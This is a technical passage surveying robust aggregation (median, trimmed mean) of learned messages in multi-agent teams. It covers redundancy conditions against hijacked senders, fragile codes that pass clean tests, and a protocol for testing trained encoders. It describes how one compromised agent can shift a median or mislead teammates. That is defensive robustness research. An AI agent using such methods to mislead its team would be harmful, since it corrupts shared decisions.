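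Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, applied the same argument to sensors that monitor a machine. A receiver can recover the machine's state despite attacks on any $q$ sensors if and only if any two different states produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. A sensor counts if its readings differ at any time during the observation period, so a longer period can help, provided the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

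Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves that a code can correct $q$ errors exactly when it can detect $2q$. If two situations differ in between $f+1$ and $2f$ messages, the attacker cannot make one look exactly like the other, but the receiver may be unable to tell which senders to believe. A car that detects an attack could at least slow down. A median gives no warning, because it returns an ordinary-looking number whether or not there is an attack.

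The same condition appears in another form in research on fault-tolerant optimisation. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) consider agents that each have a cost function, such as the cost of travelling to a meeting place. A server wants the point that minimises the honest agents' total cost. Gupta and Vaidya proved that, for smooth convex costs, the server can find this point despite $f$ bad agents exactly when the costs of any $n-2f$ agents give the same answer. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) calls this property $2f$-redundancy and points out that noise makes it hard to achieve in practice.

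For messages, the two conditions are equivalent. If any $n-2f$ honest messages determine the right action, two situations that need different actions must share fewer than $n-2f$ messages, so they differ in at least $2f+1$. Conversely, if every two such situations differ in at least $2f+1$ messages, they share fewer than $n-2f$, so any $n-2f$ honest messages determine the right action. In a team with five senders and one attacker, any three honest messages must therefore be enough to determine the right action.

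Lost messages raise the requirement. *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2022) allows $f$ agents to be bad and $r$ to respond too late, and studies how far the answer moves when only $n-2f-r$ agents determine it. The server must accept a larger error when the agents' cost functions overlap less. For messages, the confusion argument requires $2f+r+1$ differing messages, because each false message adds two to the requirement and each lost message adds one.

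### One witness among five

Suppose one of five agents sees a target and sends 1, while the other four see nothing and send 0. The mean is 0.2, which reveals the target. The median and the trimmed mean with $k=1$ are both 0, as they would be without a target.

Only one message differs between the two situations, but safety against one attacker requires three to differ. If the other agents have no information about the target, training cannot make their messages depend on it, so no encoder can make this task safe in one round. A code can get the witness's message through a median when nobody attacks, but it has a serious weakness, described below.

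A similar loss happens in distributed training without any attacker. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on data in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Most workers' gradients came from the two most common classes. With the median and related rules, which they call "middle-seekers", the classifier learned only those two of the ten classes.

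More witnesses help, but the median usually needs more than the limit of $2f+1$. Suppose three of five agents see the target and send 1, while the other two send 0. If the attacker changes one of the 1s to 0, the median is 0. Four witnesses would be enough. For an odd number of senders $n$, the median needs $(n+1)/2+f$ witnesses, which equals $2f+1$ only in the smallest possible team, $n=2f+1$. With nine senders and one attacker, it needs six.

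A trimmed mean with $k=f$ needs only $2f+1$ witnesses in a team of any size. With $f=1$, if the attacker silences one of three witnesses, trimming removes one of the two remaining 1s and the other stays in the average. The output is 1/3 with five senders and 1/7 with nine. Without a target, trimming removes the attacker's false 1 and the output is exactly 0. The receiver can therefore distinguish the two cases, but it has to learn to react to a small number. This is another reason to trim no more than the expected number of attackers requires.

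### Codes that the encoders could learn

Whether a sender is honest or controlled by an attacker, it can by itself move the median anywhere between the other senders' two middle values, but no further. This range therefore limits equally how much a sender can inform and how much it can mislead.

The table compares four codes for five senders. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an honest sender's error, and $M$ is a large number.

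| Code | Median with no attacker | What one hijacked sender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone estimates the same quantity | a good estimate | move the output to about $0.3\sigma$ from the truth |
| Everyone votes $-1$ or $+1$ | the majority's answer | change the result if the other four split evenly |
| Each sender owns a coordinate, others send 0 there | 0 in every coordinate | nothing |
| Each sender owns a coordinate, others send $\pm M$ there | every owner's value | move the output as far as $M$ |

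**Shared estimates** suit a median best. The figure of $0.3\sigma$ is an average for normally distributed errors, and it is small because the two middle honest values usually lie close together. There is also a worst-case guarantee, which Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, use for combining several models' predictions. If $H$ is any set of $n-f$ honest senders and $\bar m_H$ is their mean message, a robust rule $A$ satisfies

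$$\lVert A(m_1,\dots,m_n)-\bar m_H\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert m_i-\bar m_H\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the honest messages times a constant $\kappa$ that depends on the rule. For the trimmed mean,

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

For the median, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives

$$\kappa=4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

and also proves that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. With five senders and one attacker, the error is at most 1.6 times the honest messages' standard deviation for the trimmed mean and 2.7 times for the median. No rule can guarantee better than 0.58 times. All these guarantees become worthless if the honest messages are far apart.

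Skewed errors can also make the median differ from the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and combining more values does not remove the gap. This matters less for a communicating team than for distributed training, because a receiver trained on medians can learn to correct a constant offset.

A small error in the output can still change a decision when two options are nearly tied. Dhasade and colleagues show this for agents that send a probability for each class to a receiver, which picks the class with the highest combined probability. For a trimmed mean with five senders and one attacker, their theorem guarantees the same choice as the honest senders' average if that average's top two classes are at least $4.65\sigma_x$ apart. Here $\sigma_x$ is the senders' standard deviation on the class where they disagree most, so the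 guarantee requires close agreement among the senders and clear evidence.

**Votes** are robust when most agents have seen the relevant evidence. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The median of five votes is then right 94% of the time. This falls to 82%, barely better than a single honest agent, if one hijacked sender always votes for the wrong answer, and to 51% if two do. The median also discards the size of the majority, so a receiver cannot tell a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one. If the receiver clips every message to the range from $-1$ to $+1$, the sign of the mean gives the same answer as the median, so the median is necessary only if the receiver does not clip.

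**Owned coordinates** are a natural code for a mean. Each sender puts its private value in its own coordinate and 0 in the others, so the receiver gets all five values divided by five. A median outputs 0 in every coordinate, because four of the five entries are 0. The attacker can do no harm, but only because the output no longer contains any of the values.

### Two senders at each extreme

Owned coordinates work with a small change, in which the senders that don't own a coordinate split evenly between two extremes, $-M$ and $+M$. With three senders, one sends $-M$, another sends $+M$, and the owner sends its private value $x$. The median is $x$ as long as $x$ lies between the extremes. With five senders, two send each extreme. If each sender owns one coordinate, the five coordinates pass on all five private values exactly. Without an attacker, the receiver learns as much as it would from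 the mean.

The same idea solves the single-witness task with one coordinate. When nobody sees a target, two agents send $-1$, two send $+1$ and one sends 0, so the median is 0. If an agent sending $-1$ or $+1$ sees the target, it flips its sign, and if the agent sending 0 sees it, it sends $+1$ instead. Any one of these changes moves the median to $-1$ or $+1$, and the receiver treats either value as an alarm.

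Suppose the messages in one coordinate are $-10$, $-10$, 0.3, 10 and 10. An attacker that takes over one of the senders at $-10$ can set the median to anything from 0.3 to 10. Taking over a sender at 10 lets it set anything from $-10$ to 0.3, and taking over the owner, which sends 0.3, gives it the whole range. The output stays within the range of the honest messages, so the median has not broken down, but the code has made that range very wide. Limiting messages to the range from $-1$ to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the private values then have to fit in the same range and the attacker can still replace them.

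With $k=1$, one sender at each extreme, $+M$ and $-M$, is enough for a trimmed mean to keep the other three messages. If an attacker takes over the sender at $+M$ and sends $-M$ instead, one $-M$ survives the trimming and shifts the output by about $M/3$.

Training without attackers does not discourage this code, because it rewards private information that reaches the receiver and never penalises the open window. Teams with separate encoders may even start with the code. If random offsets keep the senders in the same order in some coordinate, the middle sender owns that coordinate. Because of starvation, nothing in that coordinate then pulls the other four senders back towards the owner. This looks like a training failure, but the receiver can use the coordinate as a private channel from its owner.

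Training through a median therefore produces a code that works with a median, but does not by itself make that code robust. The team may do well in every clean test even though any one of its members can mislead it. Experiments are needed to show whether trained encoders learn such codes, since a good score on clean tests cannot rule this out.

### When a shared encoder can form this code

If all the senders share one deterministic encoder, senders with the same input send the same message. In the single-witness task, four agents see identical empty scenes and send the same value, so that value is the median whatever the witness sends. For some of these four to send $-M$ and others $+M$, the encoder needs an input that differs between them.

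A game in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how costly identical behaviour can be. An even number of agents, $n$, each choose 0 or 1, and they earn a reward of 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. If they share a policy and have no way to tell themselves apart, each chooses 0 with the same probability $\theta$, and the expected reward is

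$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

The best they can do is $\theta=1/2$, which gives $2/2^n$, or one eighth for four agents. The median code is less demanding because it needs two agents at each extreme, and any two will do. If four agents chose their signs at random, they would split evenly 3/8 of the time. An encoder with random noise could exploit this. In a 64-coordinate message with independent choices, the witness's value would get through in about 24 coordinates, and the receiver could recognise the other coordinates by their extreme values.

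Most shared encoders don't need noise, because agents are commonly given an identifier. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the usual method, which adds a vector with a single 1 at the agent's own position to the shared network's input so that agents can behave differently. If the encoder also receives this vector, it can assign the extreme values to particular agents.

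Without an identity, agents may still infer roles from their observations. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two identical robots met in a corridor too narrow for both, so one had to give way. Robots with separate networks learned this in about 20 training iterations. Robots that shared a network needed about 300, and they used their positions and velocities to decide which one should give way. Both versions succeeded in simulation. On real robots, where velocity readings were noisy, the shared network kept switching the roles, and only 5 of 10 runs finished within a minute.

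A median code that relied on inferred roles would be just as fragile. If one of the two agents at $-M$ mistook its role and sent $+M$, three senders would be at $+M$, which would move the median to $+M$. Removing identities from a shared encoder's input therefore makes the dangerous code harder to learn and less reliable, but agents that see different things could still learn it.

### What a second round can restore

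If the agents have two rounds, they can use the first to tell each other what they saw. In the single-witness task, the witness sends 1 to everyone, and each agent keeps the largest value it has seen or received. All five now know about the target and send 1 in the second round, so the median is 1. The first round cannot also use a median, because the other agents would each get 0 and would not learn about the target before the second round.

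Without an attacker, this fully restores the information. It also works if one agent relays a false version of what it heard. If that agent sends 0 in the second round, four 1s remain. But any agent can invent a target in the first round. The honest agents then all repeat the false report, so it passes the median. Ignoring a target until two agents report it would prevent this, but would also discard a true report from a single agent.

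More rounds of communication cannot solve this problem. In the confusion argument, the hijacked agents can follow the protocol while acting as though they had seen the other situation, so every later message looks the same in A as in B. With repeated communication, the limit of $2f+1$ therefore applies to the agents' original observations instead of their messages. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the same limitation for agents that compute any joint function. If an agent changes its own starting value but otherwise obeys the rules, it affects the result and is never detected.

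*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) presents a method in which the requirement remains even with an unlimited stream of observations. Agents repeatedly exchange beliefs about which of several hypotheses is true. For each hypothesis, an agent discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest beliefs it receives, then takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own. The proof that everyone learns the truth requires that, for each pair of hypotheses, at least $2f+1$ agents can tell the two apart from their own observations, unless every agent can.

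A simulation in the same paper shows that the rule for spreading information matters even when nobody attacks. Only one of five agents had informative observations. Under each of two averaging rules, the team ruled out the false hypothesis at no more than about a fifth of the speed that the informed agent's evidence allowed. When agents used the minimum without trimming, one agent's strong evidence against a hypothesis reached everyone undiluted.

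Extra rounds help a median when a large enough minority of agents saw the target. Suppose three of seven agents see it and at most one agent is bad. The median of one round is 0 even if all seven are honest. With two rounds, each agent can accept the target if at least two agents, including itself, report having seen it. At least two of the three witnesses are honest, so every honest agent accepts the target, and at least six agents send a 1 in the second round. If there is no target, a single false report is not enough to make an honest agent accept one.

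Relays are also necessary when the receiver cannot hear the witnesses directly. If two relays give different versions of a message, the receiver cannot tell which is right, but a third can break the tie. In general, according to the survey, the message needs $2f+1$ routes with no relay in common. Lee and Panagou use similar redundancy in reinforcement learning. With at most $F$ corrupted transmissions per step, an agent accepts a message if at least $r-F$ identical copies arrive, where $r>2F$ is the number of short routes in the network. At most $F$ copies can be false, and $r-F>F$, so the agent never accepts an altered message. But they assume that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter messages in transit. If the sender were hijacked, every copy could contain the same false message.

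A bad agent can do further damage by telling different teammates different things. Suppose there is no target, and the bad agent in a team of five reports a target to two teammates but not to the other two. If each agent keeps the largest value, two honest agents send 1 in the second round and two send 0. The bad agent's second message then determines each teammate's median, so by varying that message it can make some teammates act as though there is a target and others not. This may be worse for a team than a shared mistake.

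According to the survey, preventing this requires enough separate routes and $n \ge 3f+1$ agents, where $n$ counts every agent in the exchange. Gupta and Vaidya note that agents can use a broadcast protocol to imitate a trusted server if fewer than a third of them are bad and all can reach each other directly. Five agents are therefore enough to handle one bad agent, but they need a protocol that cross-checks who sent what to whom, which simply repeating the message does not do.

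### When the receiver has evidence of its own

A receiver can safely believe a single truthful sender if it has some related evidence of its own. *Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2025) starts with one sender that may be hijacked and a receiver that makes its own observations. Both observe a long series of independent events, and the receiver knows how honest observations should be related. It checks whether the sender's reports are statistically consistent with its own observations.

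Suppose the receiver's camera detects 70% of real targets and gives a false alarm in 10% of empty scenes. One detection proves little, but if a hijacked sender reports targets in 100 empty scenes, the camera will respond to about 10 of them. True reports would have produced about 70 responses, so the difference exposes the sender.

The check protects only information that affects what the receiver sees. If the sender can distinguish red targets from blue ones but the receiver's camera responds equally to both, a hijacked sender can swap the colours in its messages without detection, provided it reports each colour as often as usual.

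Anilkumar and colleagues extended this to several senders and identified exactly which functions of the observations a receiver can recover. The receiver either computes the function with very few errors or correctly names a hijacked sender, which the team can exclude before trying again. For some functions this works even if every sender may be hijacked, so the receiver's own evidence can replace the honest majority that a median needs. But the method requires a record of what each sender reported over many steps, which a receiver that keeps only the median does not have.

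## Testing whether trained encoders send redundant messages

No published study appears to have trained a team through a median or trimmed mean of its messages and then examined what those messages contained. Ruiz and colleagues trained graph networks through exact medians, but their experiments measured accuracy, not what the nodes passed to each other. Lee and Panagou review trimmed means, but these filter the parameters that agents exchange while learning, not learned messages. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and comes from teams that sum or average their messages and from networks trained with some of their messages missing.

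### What teams send under a sum or an average

In the label-counting game described earlier, Vanneste and colleagues published the full code one averaging team had learned. Three agents shared an encoder, and each sent four numbers to identify one of eight labels. Two of the four numbers were zero for every label. The other two traced a curve, one growing roughly exponentially along it and the other logarithmically, so the average of two messages almost always identified the pair of labels behind it. The two pairs hardest to tell apart had averages only 0.05 apart, while the code's values ranged from 0 to about 12.

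With three agents, each receiver gets two messages, so the median equals the mean and this code would work unchanged. It would fail in a larger team. With eight agents, each receiver gets seven messages of at most two kinds, because each game uses only two labels. The median then equals the majority's value in every coordinate, which reveals the more common label but not how many agents have it. A trimmed mean with $k=1$ does better, but it gives the same result whether none or one of the seven messages carries a given label, and whether six or seven do. Agents need the information in every message to play this game well, so a code that ignored any of them would lose points.

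A second team whose messages were inspected had more choice about what to send. In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to defend a circle by imitating an expert that could see the whole game. Each robot decoded its teammates' messages and summed the results. When every robot could see all the attackers, a robot's message depended only on its own position, and one 8-bit number per message was enough for the team to perform nearly as well as the expert. When each robot could see only the half of the field in front of it, its message also depended on the attackers it could see.

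So the robots left out what their teammates already knew and sent what only they knew, which a median tends to discard. However, the receivers had also seen the attackers, so sending the attackers' positions would have been useless under any aggregation rule. An attacker that several senders can see but the receiver cannot would be a more informative case. The half-field version probably included such cases, but the experiment did not measure whether several defenders reported the same attacker.

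Some training methods remove redundancy on purpose. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) calls a token redundant if another token represents the same information, and penalises information that tokens share. In a traffic game, the trained agents learned exactly one token for each concept they needed, and their messages were an eighth the size of those from an earlier type of method. A similar penalty applied across senders would reduce the redundancy that a median relies on.

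### Training with missing messages

The clearest evidence that encoders can learn redundancy comes from *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), which trained one speaker and one listener to play a game. The speaker saw a photograph and described it in ten tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener had to pick out the photograph from a large set of candidates. In the noisy version, the channel replaced each token with an "unknown" marker with a fixed probability. The speaker was not told which tokens were lost, and both agents learned only from whether the listener chose correctly.

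The table gives average accuracy over ten seeds for pairs that trained with 1,024 candidates.

| Masking in training | 1,024 candidates, no masking | 1,024 candidates, half masked | 4,096 candidates, no masking | 4,096 candidates, half masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 11% | 97% | 6% |
| Half the tokens, on average | 99% | 82% | 97% | 68% |

Vital and colleagues then masked an exact number of tokens, from none to five, and averaged over ten choices of which to mask. With each extra masked token, accuracy fell only slightly for pairs trained with noise and much faster for those trained without it. With 4,096 candidates, losing five tokens hurt a pair trained with noise about as much as losing one hurt a pair trained without it, leaving both right about 75% of the time. In pairs trained without noise, the first token mattered more than the rest.

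Redundancy did little harm to accuracy here because the messages had room for it. Ten tokens allow about ten trillion different messages, and the dataset contained about a million images. But among pairs that trained with only 16 candidates, those that trained with noise scored 55% on clean messages with 1,024 candidates, compared with 67% for those that trained without it. The robustness was also specific to masking. When the experimenters added random noise to the images instead, the noise-trained pairs did no better than the others.

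The same thing happens inside single networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, found that networks trained with more dropout generally spread information more redundantly over their neurons. They measured redundancy using the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are tiny, the neurons vary together in only a few ways, so many of them carry the same information.

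Two experiments with communicating agents also suggest that encoders learn to send redundant messages, but changes in the receivers may explain the results. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, studied a speaker that guides a listener to one of five coloured landmarks. Agents trained with a quarter of the messages dropped at random coped better with dropped messages than agents trained without losses. But the speaker sent a new message at every time step, so the listener could have learned to keep moving in the same direction until the next one arrived. That would make the team more robust without any change in the speaker's code.

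In message-dropout, the receivers are certainly responsible for the team's robustness to lost messages. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, dropped each teammate's whole message with a fixed probability during training. In a game where six or eight pursuers had to surround two evaders, the best dropout rate was between 0.2 and 0.3. After training, they broke half of the links between agents. The team trained with dropout then caught more evaders than either a team trained with every message or agents that never communicated. When they broke every link, the agents that never communicated did best.

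The messages in these tests were the pursuers' raw observations, so there was no encoder to learn redundancy. Kim and colleagues also report similar gains with compressed observations, but they compressed them with an autoencoder, which normally learns to reproduce its input, not to coordinate with teammates. Each sender also had its own slot in the receiver's input, whereas a median combines the senders' messages.

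Training with failures can change the senders as well. *ResiliNet* (Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits one network across a chain of machines, with extra links that bypass each machine except the last. During training, the researchers switched off machines at random, a technique they call failout. They used four machines to recognise twelve physical activities from body sensors. Both versions in the table kept the bypass links on at all times, so they differ mainly in whether they were trained with failures.

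| Failed machines | Trained without failures | Trained with 10% failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| First | 64.4% | 97.4% |
| Second | 22.5% | 94.3% |
| Third | 92.5% | 97.7% |
| First and third | 60.1% | 97.3% |
| First and second | 8.2% | 8.0% |

The bypass links alone were not enough. When the second machine failed, accuracy fell to 22.5% even though the third machine still received the first one's output, because the third machine had not been trained to work from that output alone. Training with failures forced the layers on both sides to adapt, and here it did not reduce accuracy when all the machines worked. Higher failure rates during training did reduce it. In an image classifier that Yousefpour and colleagues split over three machines, accuracy without failures fell from 91.9% after training with 5% failures to 85.8% after training with 50%.

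In the last row of the table, two neighbouring machines fail, no link bypasses them, and accuracy falls to chance. Training taught the network to use its spare route but could not create another one. A communicating team is similarly limited by how many of its members saw the relevant evidence.

### Why surviving losses is not enough

All of these experiments removed information at random, and the receiver could usually tell what was missing. An attacker instead sends a plausible false value, which the receiver has no direct way to recognise. As the previous section explained, tolerating each false message requires two more messages to differ between situations, while tolerating each lost message requires only one more. If any five of the ten tokens in the photograph game were always enough to identify the image, the messages for any two images would have to differ in at least six positions.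 The receiver could then always recover from five lost tokens, but from only two false ones. The actual code does not have this guarantee, since masking five tokens did cause errors.

Masking random tokens is also a weaker test than masking tokens chosen by an attacker. An attacker would look for a set of tokens whose loss ruins the message, and an average over ten random sets can hide one such set.

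The more basic problem for a median is that the speaker repeats itself within one message. This helps against a bad channel but not against a hijacked speaker, who controls all ten tokens. It also doesn't help one witness's information get through a median, because the other senders outnumber that witness in every coordinate. A median needs several senders to carry the same information in the same coordinate, and none of these experiments tested whether they do.

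Dropping whole senders during training, as Kim and colleagues did, comes closest to encouraging redundancy across senders. If the encoders were also learning, a team that relied on one sender would lose reward whenever that sender was dropped. This is a good reason to expect more redundancy, but it remains a prediction.

### A test protocol

Five measurements would show whether a trained team's messages are redundant in the way a median requires. They need only the team and a simulator that can edit its messages.

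1. Remove senders one at a time, then in larger groups, and plot performance against the number left.
2. Train a small decoder to predict the task variable, meaning whatever the right action depends on, from each sender's message alone. Do the same for the aggregated message and for each sender's observation.
3. Measure how much the senders' messages differ within one situation, and divide by how much the aggregated message varies across situations.
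4. Replace one sender's message with one that the same sender sent in a different episode. Then replace the messages of a majority.
5. Repeat all of this over many seeds, and on a control team that trained on the mean with the same networks, task and training time.

When a message doesn't reveal the task variable, decoding the variable from the sender's observation in step 2 shows whether the observation lacked that information or the encoder left it out.

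Decoding alone can also mislead, because the information in a message may not affect any agent's decision. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, 2019) describes agents in simple games whose messages revealed what they were about to do but had no effect on the other agents. Swapping messages tests for an effect directly. But with a median, swapping a single message may change nothing, either because the other senders agree or because the receiver ignores all the messages. Step 4 therefore goes on to replace a majority of the messages, and if performance still holds up, the receiver is ignoring them.

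In an invented example, two teams of five senders each report a task variable $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often. The receiver acts on the sign of the median and guesses if it is zero. In the redundant team, each sender sends $y$ plus its own small offset, so that when $y=1$ the messages are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In the fragile team, two senders always send $-3$, two always send $+3$, and only the fifth sends $y$. This is the previous section's code with two senders at each extreme. The median is exactly $y$ in both teams.

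| Invented example | Redundant team | Fragile team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all five senders | 100% | 100% |
| One sender removed | 100% | 50% |
| Two removed | 100% | 70% |
| Three removed | 100% | 50% |
| Four removed | 100% | 60% |
| Decoding $y$ from the median | 100% | 100% |
| Decoding $y$ from one message | 100% for every sender | 100% for one, 50% for four |
| Disagreement divided by variation | 0.14 | 2.7 |
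| One message swapped with one from an episode with the opposite $y$ | 100% | 80% |
| One message replaced by the most harmful value | 100% | 40% |

The removal and swap figures are averages over every choice of senders. Nearly every test distinguishes the teams except clean accuracy and decoding from the median. Accuracy that rises as senders are removed is a warning sign. Removing a second sender raises the fragile team's accuracy from 50% to 70%, because removing one sender unbalances the extremes and removing another sometimes restores the balance.

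In real tasks, even a perfectly redundant team may perform worse as senders are removed, because each sender's evidence is imperfect. With the 80%-accurate voters from the previous section, the majority's accuracy falls from 94% with five voters to 90% with three and 80% with one. The removal curve should therefore be compared with the best performance the remaining observations allow, rather than with a flat line.

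The swap in step 4 makes the fragile team look safer than it is. Four of its senders always send the same number, so replacing one of their messages with another from the same sender changes nothing. But an attacker who controls one of them can send the opposite extreme, as in the last row of the table. To measure this in a trained team, the protocol should include a second test alongside the swap that sets each sender's message to a huge positive and then a huge negative number, and records both outputs.

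The removal test can also miss a fragile code. If one of the senders at $-3$ is removed, the average of the two middle values is 2 when $y=1$ and 1 when $y=-1$. A receiver that gets the missing sender's identity as input could learn to tell these apart. So if the receiver trained with missing senders, the fragile team might pass much of the removal test without its code becoming any safer. Dropping senders in training discourages dependence on the fifth sender, but it may not eliminate the extreme values.

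The eigenvalues that Marshall and Kirchner use need similar care. They come from a matrix containing the covariance of each pair of senders' messages across situations. In both invented teams, this matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero, which suggests a highly redundant code. But the corresponding eigenvector gives all five senders equal weight in the redundant team and puts all the weight on one sender in the fragile team.

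The mean-trained control shows whether the median contributed to the redundancy. Senders may produce redundant messages just because their observations overlap, especially if they share an encoder. In the best test task, each sender would see some information that its teammates also see and some that only it sees, and its message would be too small to carry both. If training through a median encourages redundancy, the median-trained team should send more of the shared information than the control does.

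Redundancy should be measured separately for each receiver. Lee and Panagou point out that agents filtering incoming values independently may keep different teammates' values. The same applies to messages, so one agent may be well protected while another depends on a single sender.

### Lessons from a 25-seed study

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) is a good model for the decoding and the statistics. In one of its simulated tasks, a drone can see which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. At each step the drone sends one of four symbols, whose meanings the two agents learn together. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs from different random seeds, and the pairs succeeded in about 98% of episodes on average.

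A decoder trained on one pair's symbols named the right sector 53.5% of the time. Always naming the most common sector would have been right 44.5% of the time, so the symbols added only nine points. Chauhan and Bera used this baseline rather than the 25% chance rate for four sectors, which the decoder more than doubled. Redundancy tests should do the same, especially when comparing decoders for different senders.

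They also tested several possible meanings for the symbols. A lookup table from symbol to meaning beat the most common answer by 17.6 points for the sector and by 16.7 points for the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer. The symbols apparently mixed the two, so a protocol that decoded only one variable could miss much of what a team sends. The choice of measure also mattered. By a normalised measure of shared information, the symbols seemed to carry almost as much information about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way (0.218) as about the sector (0.232), but the lookup table's gain for the first of these was only 0.3 points.

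The number of seeds changed some of the conclusions. In a harder task, where two robot arms carry a bar, starting with a receiver that could already interpret a code raised the success rate by 37 percentage points with 12 seeds, 27 with 16, and 30 with 25. Some pairs in that task mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, so the average described few of them. Redundancy could vary in the same way, with some seeds producing redundant codes and others fragile ones, so the plot should show each seed as its own point. Testing a code too early could also be misleading, because one kind of run that looked like a failure at 38% success reached 98% later in training.

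When a vehicle received symbols from a drone trained with a different seed, success fell from 98.0% to 14.4%, averaged over all 600 combinations. A scripted vehicle that received no messages reached 24.2%. The best translation of one drone-vehicle pair's symbols into another's recovered only 17% of the loss. A scrambled control recovered 9%, so only part of the gain came from a real match between the codes.

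A redundancy test therefore needs a new decoder for every seed, and it should average the scores across seeds, not the messages. The finding also matters when an agent is replaced with one from another training run. The experiment used a single sender and four discrete symbols, but if real-valued messages differ between seeds in the same way, an honest replacement would send values that mean something else to its new team. It would then count as one of the $f$ bad senders that the median can tolerate, leaving less protection against real attackers.

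## Clean performance against teams trained on the mean

Statistics gives one reason to expect a median to cost something even when nobody attacks. Suppose each of $n$ senders reports the same quantity with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of the reports has variance $\sigma^2/n$. In a large team, the median's variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4n\,p(0)^2}$$

where $p(0)$ is the height of the errors' probability density at its centre. For normal errors $p(0)=1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the median's variance is $\pi\sigma^2/2n$, or 1.57 times the mean's. A median of 100 messages is then about as precise as a mean of 64.

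Small teams lose slightly less precision. With five senders, the median's variance is 1.43 times the mean's, so a median of five values is about as precise as a mean of 3.5. Dropping only one value at each end lowers the ratio to 1.14. An even number of senders also helps, because averaging the two middle values uses more of the data. The median's ratio is 1.19 with four senders and 1.29 with six.

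### Why learned messages need not follow the ratio

The figure of 1.57 depends on the errors being normal. The table gives the median's variance divided by the mean's for three error distributions.

| Shape of the errors | Five senders | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no tails | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| Normal | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Laplace, with a sharp peak and heavy tails | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When errors have heavy tails, the median is more accurate than the mean even without an attacker. An encoder that is usually precise but occasionally misreads a scene badly produces such errors. Training also shapes the errors, and training through a median somewhat favors encoders whose errors a median handles well.

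A ratio of variances is also a poor guide to how often the team acts correctly. Suppose five senders report a quantity with normal errors, and the receiver needs only its sign. If the quantity is one standard deviation of a single report's error from zero, the mean has the right sign 98.7% of the time and the median 96.9%. At two standard deviations, both are right more than 99.9% of the time. A 43% increase in variance can therefore lower accuracy by almost two percentage points or by practically nothing, depending on how often the quantity is close to zero.

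The statistical predictions are furthest off when agents don't all report the same quantity. A variance ratio doesn't describe the harm from losing a single witness's report. Nor does it describe the code with two senders at each extreme, which doesn't reduce clean performance at all. The clean gap between a median team and a mean team could therefore be far larger than the statistics suggest, or zero, and only experiments can settle which.

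### Vehicles that pool what they see

The closest experiment comes from cooperative perception, in which vehicles pool sensor information to detect objects. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied vehicles that send each other learned intermediate representations, much like the messages of a communicating team. The training is supervised, using labelled objects instead of reward. The table shows average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms, up to 100 for a perfect detector.

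| Aggregation rule | Four agents, no attack | Six agents, no attack | Four agents, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.93 | 92.94 | 52.31 |
| Soft median | 89.67 | 92.49 | 61.37 |
| Median | 87.12 | 90.75 | 67.70 |

Training with the hard median instead of the mean lowered the clean score by 2.8 points with four agents and 2.2 with six. The soft median lowered it by less than half a point with four agents and by 0.45 with six. These losses are small on a 100-point scale, but so is the gain from adding teammates. Going from four agents to six raised the mean-trained team's score by 3.0 points, and the hard median's 2.2-point loss with six agents cancels most of that gain.

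Six agents with a median did as well as about 4.5 agents with a mean, by linear interpolation. If the messages were independent, normally distributed measurements of the same quantity, the expected figure would be about 4.7. The agreement is probably partly luck, since vehicles in different places are not measuring the same quantity.

Tu and colleagues give no error bars in their tables, so it is hard to tell whether differences of a few tenths are real. The hard median's gap from the mean is more believable than the soft median's because it has the same sign and a similar magnitude for both team sizes.

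How to interpret the gap also depends on how the model in each row was trained. If each version was trained with its own rule, the 2.8-point gap reflects both the information a median discards and any difficulty in training through it. If a median replaced the mean in an already trained network, some of the gap comes from a mismatch that retraining might remove. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

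### When the median is worth its cost

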